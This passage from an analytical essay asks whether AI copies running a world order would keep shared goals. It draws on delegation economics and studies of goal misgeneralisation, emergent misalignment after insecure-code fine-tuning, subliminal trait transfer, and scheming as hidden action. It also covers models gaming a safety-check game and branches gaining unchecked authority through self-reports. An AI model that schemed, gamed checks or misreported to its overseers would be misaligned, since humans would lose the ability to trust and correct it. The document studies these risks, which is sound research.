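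Hanson also argues from history that evolution and human organisations have often produced strongly shared values on a small scale, as in a single brain or a work team, but much less in a species, a nation or the world. This is a fair reason for caution, though the record comes from creatures that could not copy their minds. A nation has to raise and persuade each new citizen, and gets a different person every time. A body may be a closer comparison for AI copies, since its trillions of cells carry nearly identical genes. Those cells mostly cooperate, but some mutate and become cancerous.

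Even if shared values were worth what they cost, Hanson thinks it would follow only that organisations should be somewhat larger than they are now. A toy model shows how he and Dai can reach such different conclusions. Suppose each worker adds 1,000 units of output and each pair of workers loses one unit through friction. With *n* workers, the organisation produces

1,000*n* − *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

which is highest at about 1,000 workers. If shared goals remove 90 per cent of the friction, the best size is about 10,000, and if they remove 99 per cent, it is about 100,000. It becomes unlimited only if the friction disappears altogether. The model is crude, since in a real hierarchy most pairs of workers never deal with each other. But it suggests that the premise about the size of organisations is too vague to support a conclusion about the whole world. One would have to know how much of the friction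 comes from values and how fast the rest grows.

A singleton might not need to be the most efficient size, because it has no competitors. A wasteful world order could last a long time if its parts stayed loyal. Size matters more for whether an order of copies would come to govern the world by outcompeting everyone else.

Hanson also objects that running one version everywhere would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has learned it all. The mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than the best mind for that job. He also suspects that making human minds more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, perhaps mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped them to fit into loyal teams. This seems plausible for emulations, but it applies less to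 AI systems that were never human, because evolution has not already made that trade-off in them.

Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *Cooperate or Specialize*, compares groups of copies with family clans. Families have strong reasons to cooperate, yet modern firms and governments mostly do without clan loyalties because they gain more from flexibility and specialisation. He expects societies of emulations to be wary of clans of copies for the same reason. A world order that shared this wariness would deliberately mix its lineages. It would have more talents to draw on, but could no longer rely on shared goals to keep the peace.

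### Contracts and the people who enforce them

Hanson argues that shared values may also be unnecessary, because property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. Farmers have long worked hard under threat of starvation without any devotion to a larger whole. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Once a legal system exists, applying it among copies of the same person takes little extra effort.

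Hanson also expects short-lived workers. In the summary of his book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that will be deleted after a short task, and whole teams are usually copied together. An economy could therefore use the staffing practices Shulman describes without developing superorganisms.

Contracts work well for the energy branch but less well for the security branch, because a singleton has no outside court to enforce them. If the security branch breaks its contract, the top has no other force to collect the penalty. It could divide the branch into forces that police each other, but then it would depend on those forces not colluding. Shulman's proposal to staff the army and police with tested copies applies to the posts where contracts help least. So even an order that followed Hanson's advice in most of its economy might benefit from shared values among the few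 systems that control its weapons.

### Can copies specialise and stay loyal?

Dai accepts that specialisation is a problem for emulations. An employer can either give each job to the person who is best at it, and so have workers with different values, or use copies of one person, who share values but may be mediocre at many of the jobs. He thinks AGI could escape this trade-off, because each copy could specialise in some area and "probably" still keep the values of the whole, so he expects organisations of AGIs to grow larger than organisations of emulations.

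Bostrom describes a compromise for emulations, in which one very versatile person is copied and the copies then train for different professions, such as accounting or electrical engineering. This gives the group varied skills but not varied talents. Patel expects something similar for AI. Facts take up so little space that nearly every model could store most of them, so a plumbing model might know a good deal of physics. He expects the copies to differ in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which take up more space.

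None of this shows that goals would survive the training. Dai presents his claim as probable and gives no mechanism for it, so he does not answer Hanson's worry that values and knowledge may be hard to separate. Developers can test whether specialisation changes a system's goals, and an experiment would be better evidence than either side's intuition.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in the discussion below Dai's post. He said the trouble at the large companies where he had worked was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand, not that his own goals got in the way. Workers who fully shared the company's aims might still be unable to learn the whole plan. Dai replied that such a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would bring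 a clear gain, a model he took from Hanson. Shah worried that each division would become a monopoly, and that without competition nobody could tell whether it was doing well. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lose money without helping the others enough to make up for it.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than other coordination problems do. Dai was less sure than his post suggests. He said he remained uncertain because Hanson had remarked that many other factors influence coordination. Dai could not find where Hanson listed those factors, and Hanson had not answered when he asked. The premise about the size of organisations therefore remains unsettled, since Hanson, its best-known critic, has not said what else limits their size, and Dai, who defends it, does not know.

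Under the divisions model, a branch that rarely heard from the top would also have years to adapt to its own conditions. The top would be relying on the branch's original goals to last through those years.

### Why the argument fails for specialised services

Shah and Dai agree that the argument does not apply to Drexler's collection of services, in which each system performs one kind of task. Shah expects principal–agent problems between such services because developers optimise each of them for its own task. Suppose developers score a service that inspects turbines by the faults it catches, and a service that schedules power stations by the cost of electricity. The inspector does best by reporting every suspected crack, while the scheduler does best if it can ignore most of the reports. Each needs information that the other has but cannot safely rely on what the other reports.

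The order could run 10,000 exact copies of the inspector, and they would agree with each other about cracks but still disagree with the scheduler. The premise that the systems share goals is false from the first day, before any system has learned or drifted.

This does not make the services rivals to the top of the order, because their narrow tasks still give them few conflicting aims. But without assurance that its parts share the same aims, the order has to rely more on monitoring. An order of copies has the opposite problem, because its parts may agree about everything and also be capable of any task.

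Dai concludes that competition would push developers away from services and towards AGI, since an AGI that improved itself would have no agency costs while doing the research. Shah found this reasonable but thought it missed the main case for services, that they may be easier to build. An established singleton would face no such competition. It could keep its services despite the conflicts among them, and accept the extra supervision, if it judged them less dangerous than a united workforce.

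## How instructions and information are lost in delegation

AI systems are hard to supervise when the supervisor cannot see everything they see and do. Rauba and colleagues observe that if it could, there would be little reason to delegate. Subordinate systems read material that does not fit into the supervisor's context window, and their explanations for their decisions may leave out the reasoning behind those decisions. Even if the supervisor could inspect every number inside a subordinate, it could not reliably work out the subordinate's goals from them.

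### Why secrets cost more when goals differ

Hidden information is what an agent knows about itself before the principal hires it. Suppose research teams offer new patrol systems to the security branch. A good system is worth 10 to the branch and costs 7 to build, while a poor one is worth 2 and costs 1. If the branch cannot tell them apart and expects half of them to be good, it will pay at most 6. No team will build a good system at that price, so the branch gets only poor ones and loses the gain of 3 that each good one would have brought. This would not happen if the teams wanted what the branch wanted, because they would tell it which systems were good. Rauba and colleagues give the classic example of this problem, Akerlof's (1970) market for used cars.

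Hidden action takes place after the delegation. When the agent is an AI system, it includes choosing which language model does the work as well as how hard to work, as Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. The principal sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share of its value. In a simplified version with invented figures, a strong model produces work worth 90 at a cost of 20, and a weak one produces work worth 70 at a cost of 5. A principal who could see the choice would pay for the strong model and keep 70. If the choice is hidden, the agent will use the strong model only if its share is at least 75 per cent, which leaves the principal with 22.5. The principal therefore does better to offer about 7 per cent, accept the weak model and keep 65.

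Sreenivas and Larson fitted their full model to the test scores of six pairs of open language models. They then had simple learning algorithms play the principal and the agent, and both settled close to what the theory predicts. The simulation tests the contract but not AI systems' motives, because they built in the agent's incentive to save money.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models respond to such incentives. In the game, each model chooses among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, and the partner must pay to check and give up a reward. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the share of the team's reward that went to the model under test. In one setting, the check cost that model 0.45 and brought the team 1.0, so a model maximising only its own payoff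 would check only if its share was at least 45 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the break-even point and always checked when it was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of cases where checking left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. The experiment shows that a badly designed payoff can lead some systems to act against the group's interests, and that models differ a lot in how closely they follow the payoff. It doesn't show that the models had interests of their own, because the experiment assigned the payoffs.

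Whether AI systems bring conflicting interests with them is more disputed. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that models have adopted one in controlled tests. Rauba and colleagues give such tests more weight and treat scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, as a standard principal–agent problem. A system that already misbehaves and conceals it is a case of hidden action, while one that behaves well until people trust it with more power is a case of hidden information. Both papers are conceptual and report no experiments, so the strength of their claims about AI systems' motives depends on the tests they cite.

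### What shared goals leave unsolved

Dai would avoid all these costs by using copies, which can ask each other for honest answers. In the comments on Dai's post, Shah objected that honest copies still know different things, and that someone has to pass that knowledge between them. Dai thought this would cost much less than mistrust does. He also asked Shah not to call it "asymmetric information", since economists use that term for cases where people have reason to withhold what they know. Shah considered "communication costs", but that left out differences in competence. A turbine inspector can tell a scheduler exactly what is wrong with a blade, and the scheduler may still not know what to do about it.

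Shah suggested that it might be most efficient not to explain the full plan to loyal workers, given the effort explaining would take. Neither he nor Dai quantified this, but economists had already worked out the theory. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Marschak and Radner study groups whose members all want the same result but must each act on different information.

Suppose two power stations share a line that can carry extra power from only one of them at a time. Each controller can see only whether its own district needs extra power, which happens half the time, independently of the other district. Meeting a district's need is worth 10. If both stations send power at once, the line trips, for a loss of 12. At least one district needs extra power three quarters of the time, so controllers who knew both districts' needs would earn 7.5 on average. Without any messages, they would average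 only 2 if each sent power whenever its own district needed it. Their best rule without messages is to let only one station send power, which earns 5 on average.

The team loses 2.5 although its members agree about everything. A short message from one controller to the other would prevent the loss, but if sending it caused a loss greater than 2.5, a loyal team would not send it. So Shah's suggestion is at least coherent. It may be wrong in practice, since sending messages between AI systems takes few resources, but somebody also has to read them and know what to leave out.

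### Failures among systems with the same task

Current AI systems offer some evidence of how large these losses are. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of language models working in groups, for instance as the programmers and managers of an imaginary software company. The records came from seven frameworks for running such groups, which failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Human experts read about 150 records and sorted the failures into 14 types, and a language model then labelled the full collection by type.

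Only a minority of the failures were losses of information. The most common type, at 15.7 per cent, was repeating steps, and another 13.2 per cent were mismatches between a system's reasoning and its actions. Lost context, restarted conversations, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored messages together made up about 15 per cent. In one of these cases, a system operating a phone knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing.

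Cemri and colleagues mostly used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also did not test one system working alone on the same tasks, so their failure rates do not measure how much of the trouble came from delegation. They give better evidence that organisation matters. Without changing the underlying model, they raised one framework's success by 9.4 per cent by giving its "chief executive" the last word, and by 15.6 per cent by adding a check against the task's overall aim. A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it gives no measure of how often the same lapses do no harm.

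Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, ran the comparison that Cemri and colleagues lacked, using a design close to a team of copies. They asked four language models for simple facts, such as the year a book was published. In one arrangement, a single system searched the web itself. In another, it had to pass each question to a fresh instance of the same model, which searched and sent back only its final answer. On facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements got 77 per cent right. On newer facts, the single system got 75 per cent right and the delegating system 66 per cent. When the delegating system could choose whether to answer from memory, it did slightly worse, at 64 per cent.

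Much of the damage occurred as one system passed the request to another. When OpenAI's GPT-5 was asked for the release year of the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told its subordinate to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subordinate correctly replied 2015, which was useless as an answer to the original question. Delegating systems often added details like "song" to their requests, and for new books, which were unfamiliar to them, the details were mostly wrong.

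Information was also lost when subordinates reported back. When a website refused access, a single system answered 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent when delegation was compulsory. A likely reason is that the system in charge often never learned about the obstacle. Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling the subordinates to report such problems. On questions about economic growth, this raised GPT-5's score from 35 to 44 per cent, still far below the 89 per cent it reached alone, and lowered another model's score from 73 to 64 per cent. Having subordinates send back the full record of every search might work better, but it would cancel the savings that made delegation attractive.

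These results do not show that delegation always loses information. The weakest of the four models did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions, and newer models may write better requests. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a system whose subordinates tended to search aimlessly, or to recheck known facts, when they received an instruction with no explanation. Its developers made the main system explain why each task mattered, what it had already established and which leads it had ruled out. A longer brief takes more effort to write and read, so the main system still faces the same trade-off as the controllers at the two power stations.

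### How much survives a long chain of command?

All of these groups were small and had only one or two levels of command, while a world order would need many. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant claimed that laws lose force as a government's reach grows. He thought that a single power ruling everyone would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, which is partly why he preferred separate states.

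In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson described a mechanism that could produce such a loss. If each superior passes on a share *a* of the intention it received, *a*^*n* of the original intention is left after it has been passed down *n* times. If every superior has ten subordinates, an instruction passed down seven times reaches ten million systems.

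| Share passed on each time (*a*) | Share left after seven hand-downs | Hand-downs before less than half is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 6 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 68 |
| 0.999 | 99.3% | 692 |

Williamson wanted to explain why firms stop growing. A worker at the bottom costs about the same however many managers are above him, but his work is worth less to the owner if little of the owner's intention reaches him. If he costs half of what perfectly directed work would be worth, a firm with *a* at 0.9 should stop growing at six hand-downs. With *a* at 0.99, it could grow to 68 hand-downs, and if each manager had ten subordinates, it would have more workers than the Earth has atoms. The model therefore supports Kant if AI systems are about as unreliable as in the first row, but hardly supports him if they are ten times better.

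Nobody has measured *a* for a large hierarchy of AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the same formula with an illustrative loss of 3 per cent each time, which comes to about 14 per cent after five agents and 26 per cent after ten. The results of Stojanovska and colleagues suggest a very rough value of 0.88 for new facts, since the systems kept 66/75 of their accuracy on these with delegation, and all of it on old ones. Seven delegations at 0.88 would leave 41 per cent. That figure can't be applied to a whole order, because the loss seems to be concentrated in matters that the superior knows little about, which are also the matters it has most reason to delegate.

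A flatter order would lose less. If each superior could direct a thousand systems, instructions would reach a billion systems in three hand-downs, and about 73 per cent of the intention would survive even with *a* at 0.9. But a superior with a thousand subordinates has less time to explain things to each, so *a* might fall.

### Are losses ever corrected?

Williamson's formula assumes that nobody further down ever repairs a loss. This looks too pessimistic for AI systems, which can forward the top's exact words through any number of levels. A grid controller that had both the original order and its superior's version could notice a conflict between them. But forwarding can't convey anything the top never put into words, such as its concern for the fish in the river.

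Current systems often don't forward the user's original instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a main system summarises a user's task, gives a subordinate only part of it, and lets the subordinate act with credentials that do not identify the user. The final action may have little to do with what the user authorised, even though every credential is valid. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each system in such a chain will carry out anything that does not break a clear safety rule, so that small misunderstandings are passed down the chain. They propose that systems stop and question ambiguous orders, but have not tested this.

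In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), groups of AI systems that challenged each other's answers made 22.7 per cent fewer errors on average, while groups whose members worked separately corrected nothing. If such checking removed the same proportion of the loss at every hand-down, and *a* were 0.9, the share left after seven hand-downs would rise from 48 to about 57 per cent. The checks would have to catch nine errors in ten to raise it to 93 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how far errors multiply under a central coordinator, and the limit depends on how many errors the coordinator detects.

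Checks can also make things worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of systems working on a forecasting question. The later systems never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain ended with a confident forecast based on very little evidence. On another question, systems that criticised one another abandoned a correct minority view. Checkers that are copies of the systems they check may also share those systems' blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that at least one system in every chain check against an independent source.

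To correct a mistake at the bottom, the top has to learn about it, and reports pass through the same seven levels as orders. If reports lose as much as orders do, about 23 per cent would survive the round trip with *a* at 0.9, and 87 per cent with *a* at 0.99.

The survival of 99.3 per cent of an intention is also ambiguous. It could mean that every system does nearly all of what the top wanted, in which case little is lost. It could also mean that 99.3 per cent of systems receive an order and the rest do not. If the top ordered ten million armed systems to stand down, about 70,000 would then remain on alert. If the misses are random, the top can repeat the order, leaving about 490 on alert after the second attempt and three or four after the third. If the misses occur because one faulty relay drops every message, repeating the order achieves nothing, and the top needs another route.

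### Measured targets

An order can also reach the bottom of the chain intact and still do harm because its target leaves something out. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws attention away from the others.

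Suppose a power station's controller divides ten units of computing time between producing electricity and checking the turbines for wear, and the station's long-term value is the product of the units spent on each. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the energy branch rewards only electricity, the controller may spend all ten units on it, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a principal may do better by not rewarding performance at all, even on a task it can measure perfectly. This works only if the agent will do a reasonable amount of every task without a reward. They also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

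A further experiment with Malenfant's game shows this problem clearly. An automatic method rewrote the models' instructions to raise their score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of decisions to check for hidden dangers fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The unsafe option in those games always had the highest listed value, so a model could avoid it without checking. When Malenfant changed the link between value and danger, the success rate fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another.

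The new instructions would have looked perfect to anyone who saw only the score. Malenfant also developed a method that rewards checks according to how much they contribute to the result. Models trained this way kept checking and coped much better with the changed games, though some weaker models still made poor use of what they learned. So the principal can reduce the problem by measuring how a part gets its results, if it knows which steps matter.

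### When lost information shifts authority

A part of the system that misunderstands its orders wastes effort and may do great damage, but it is not a rival decision centre. The top of the system can restore compliance once it finds out what went wrong. GPT-5's subordinate would have looked up the novel if its superior had corrected the request, and a controller that neglected its turbines because of a bad target would inspect them if given a better one.

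The top may never find out if it depends on the part's own reports. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that current AI systems often get work based on quality scores they report themselves, and argues that relying on such claims can make the results worse. The same could happen with a whole branch. Suppose the energy branch reports that the grid has no power to spare for the research branch, and the top has no other information about the grid. The top will probably accept the report, and the energy branch will in effect decide how much research the order does. The energy branch then has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and it may have acquired that authority without wanting it, just by making a cautious forecast.

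A few meters that send readings directly to the top might be enough for the top to learn the truth and overrule the branch, unless the systems that read them collude with the branch. But if the branch also controls all the meters, the top could order it to release the power, be told that it had, and have no way to check.

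## How systems with the same training come to pursue different goals

An energy branch that holds back power because of a cautious forecast will release it when somebody corrects the forecast, but if it has acquired the goal of keeping its reserves full for their own sake, it will find another reason to keep them. Its goals may have gone wrong during training or changed later. Whether the same thing happened in the other branches matters just as much for the order as a whole.

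### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and got to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. It seemed to have learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

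Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was incompetence rather than goal misgeneralisation. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, doing worse than if it had stood still.

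The reward in CoinRun was also correct. As the designers intended, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It scored badly on this measure, unlike a power station's controller that neglects its turbines because the energy branch rewards only electricity. That controller has a flawed reward and scores well on it.

Value drift takes time, whereas the CoinRun agent already tended to go right when its training ended, though nobody could see this until the coins moved. An observer might confuse the two because in both cases a system stops doing what was intended. The top could undo value drift by restoring the system as it was after training, but restoring the CoinRun agent would bring back the same fault.

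Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that another agent came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without any information about rewards there. So the problem can be fixed, at least in a game whose designers know what to look for. In a power station, somebody would have to notice that pursuing the stand-in might not achieve the intended goal.

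Similar results now exist for language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on questions whose right answer was always option A learned to aim for the position of the answer. The experimenters built in this pattern deliberately, as Langosco and colleagues had. Shah and colleagues also describe an unplanned case, in which OpenAI's early model InstructGPT gave informative answers even when they were harmful. None of these studies shows how often goal misgeneralisation happens by accident in large systems.

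Shah and colleagues explain that when two goals fit the training equally well, the one a system learns depends on the biases of its design and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. Two systems with identical training could therefore end up with different goals. Chance may matter less than this suggests, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same misbehaviour whichever random numbers they used. Whoever is at the top can also avoid this variation by training one system and copying it.

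### Learning on the job

The copies still have to learn after they start work, and *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Finnveden and Riedel, explains why that could change their goals. Digital error correction can keep stored data intact for millions of years, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise while a program is working properly. Hanson's worry that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind applies here too. If a system's goal consisted of many heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to, improving a heuristic might also slightly change the goal. *AGI and Lock-in* says that such changes might be exceptionally rare, but that it is hard to be confident of this.

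A system's success can also create the situation in which its goal goes wrong. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where the last trees could not grow back, it had no chance to learn restraint.

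A system can change its behaviour without drifting. A security system that learns a group has been hiding weapons, for example, should treat that group differently. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that one sign of a problem is a verdict that depends on the order in which the system receives the arguments, when by its own standards the order should not matter. If copies of one system run the world order, two of them could receive the same evidence in a different sequence and reach opposite verdicts, and it might be impossible to say which one had drifted.

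### When the world turns out to be different

A goal refers to things in the world, and a system may discover that the world does not contain them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because a system's "ontology" is its model of what exists.

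De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. Let *U* be the value of each state in the old model, and let *φ* match each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one. The value of a new state *s* is then *U*(*φ*(*s*)). If *φ*(*s*) covers several old states, their values are averaged. He chooses *φ*, along with a second map from old states to new ones, so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible.

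He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation matched the old ends to the new ones and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted the second place from the left, it would have valued the new middle place about half as much as the new second place, a preference that its old goal did not contain.

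De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for simple models, and takes too much computation for large ones. His program also found different translations depending on where its search began, and he reported the best of ten runs. Copies that each ran such a search might settle on different translations of the same goal.

The same thing could happen in the three-branch order without any new physics. The top has told every system to protect "the inhabitants", and in training the inhabitants were all biological humans. Then the research branch creates the first emulations. The security branch recognises inhabitants by their birth records, so it treats an emulation as unlicensed software. The energy branch recognises them by whether a power cut would harm them, so it reserves electricity for emulations as it does for hospitals. Both branches still aim to protect the inhabitants, but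 they are about to come into conflict over whether emulations count.

The system at the top could settle this disagreement with a ruling, if both branches cared what it meant by the word. For complex goals, *AGI and Lock-in* tends to favour parts that try to do what a central interpreter wants, because parts that each hold their own version of the goal are more likely to diverge. The drawback is that if the interpreter makes a mistake, every part makes it too.

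### Systems that build other systems

A network can also learn a different goal from the one it was trained for. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call a learning algorithm a "base optimiser" because it searches for a network that does well in training. The network it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. They call such a network a "mesa-optimiser", and the problem of giving it the right objective "inner alignment". Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

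In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect mesa-optimisers in capable systems because a compact search procedure takes up less room than a long list of responses, copes better with varied surroundings, and helps with any task that requires planning. This argument is plausible but does not rest on observation. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun results do not confirm it, because an agent can run to the right without searching for anything.

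In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant use "subsystem alignment" to mean keeping a system's components from working at cross purposes or optimising for unintended goals. They see a danger even when an agent's only helpers are copies of itself, because with enough copies it could search by brute force for whatever scores highest, and might find something that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose the energy branch has a million copies look for the cheapest way to run the grid. The winning plan may be cheap only because the cost formula leaves out repairs. Even if every copy is loyal, together they can find the plan that most exploits this omission.

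The CoinRun agent is a small example of this divergence. Two of its components, the critic and the actor, trained together on a single reward but learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. The critic estimates how good each situation is, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to situations the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions at the wall where levels end, whether or not there was a coin, while the actor learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest.

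A loyal research branch could therefore still fill the order with disloyal systems, because each system it trains might learn a stand-in for the goal the branch intended.

### Can a copy learn a trade and keep its values?

Copying avoids that risk only until the copies specialise. Dai thought they could do so and "probably" keep the values of the whole. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report evidence against this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, and it gave violent advice. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned,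 compared with none before. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the intent behind the answers as well as their content. If they are right, learning a dangerous skill does less harm when the training makes a legitimate purpose clear. That would matter most to the security branch, which needs systems that can write attacks to test its own defences.

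These numbers are limited evidence, because the main test used eight questions and another language model judged the answers. Betley and colleagues say that the results may not predict harm in practice. They also distinguish this "emergent misalignment" from goal misgeneralisation, because the behaviour is diffuse and not directed at any goal. A security branch misaligned in this way might be vicious without being organised enough to rival those at the top.

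Harmless specialisation is the more important case, since few orders would train their turbine inspectors on sabotage, but the evidence on it is mixed. The model trained on secure code stayed aligned on Betley and colleagues' questions. However, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training. Dai's "probably" may be fair for a short course in turbines, but it is much less convincing for one in sabotage. Neither result is much evidence of what twenty years in either job would do.

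Copies that undergo the same bad fine-tuning may at least go wrong in similar ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from fine-tuning was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity beforehand could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. Copies in the same trade would then still resemble each other, and differences would arise mainly between trades.

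### Traits that pass between copies

Copies may also pick up traits from each other. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted sequences and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

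They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student learned from the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8 per cent.

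These traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. It covers a teacher and a student that start identical, where the teacher has taken one small step in learning anything. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any material, it will also move towards what the teacher learned. Merely reading the numbers had no effect on a model.

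Abilities can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of the model Qwen3.6 got better at counting letters by training on a skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions. In the most successful version of the experiment, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 per cent. A model with a different base learned nothing from the same kind of material.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In their tests on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually faded when the opening instructions differed from those used in training. In one case, a student model named wolves in about 50 per cent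 of its answers with the training instructions but 13 per cent without them, close to the 9 per cent before training.

The theorem does not refute them, because it gives the direction in which a student moves but not how far. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT results depend on a similar shortcut. But Cloud and colleagues saw something similar in a small image classifier, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper may be too strong. Hidden transmission is probably real, but a careful developer could probably avoid much of it.

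An order of copies would have to take that care because it would want to share what its copies learn, as Patel's mega-Sundar constantly does. If the research branch trained every new system on the security branch's records, the systems running the power stations might pick up some of that branch's harshness, even if the records contained only numbers. An order whose systems were built on different base models would be better protected against this.

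### Long tasks and bad handovers

Even without further training, a system can drift from its goal during one long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage an imaginary investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent messages that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. They scored drift from 0 to 1. A model that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares for its goal when left alone, but 60 per cent under pressure, scored 0.2.

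When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions, with 20 runs in each setting. More emphatic instructions helped a lot. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

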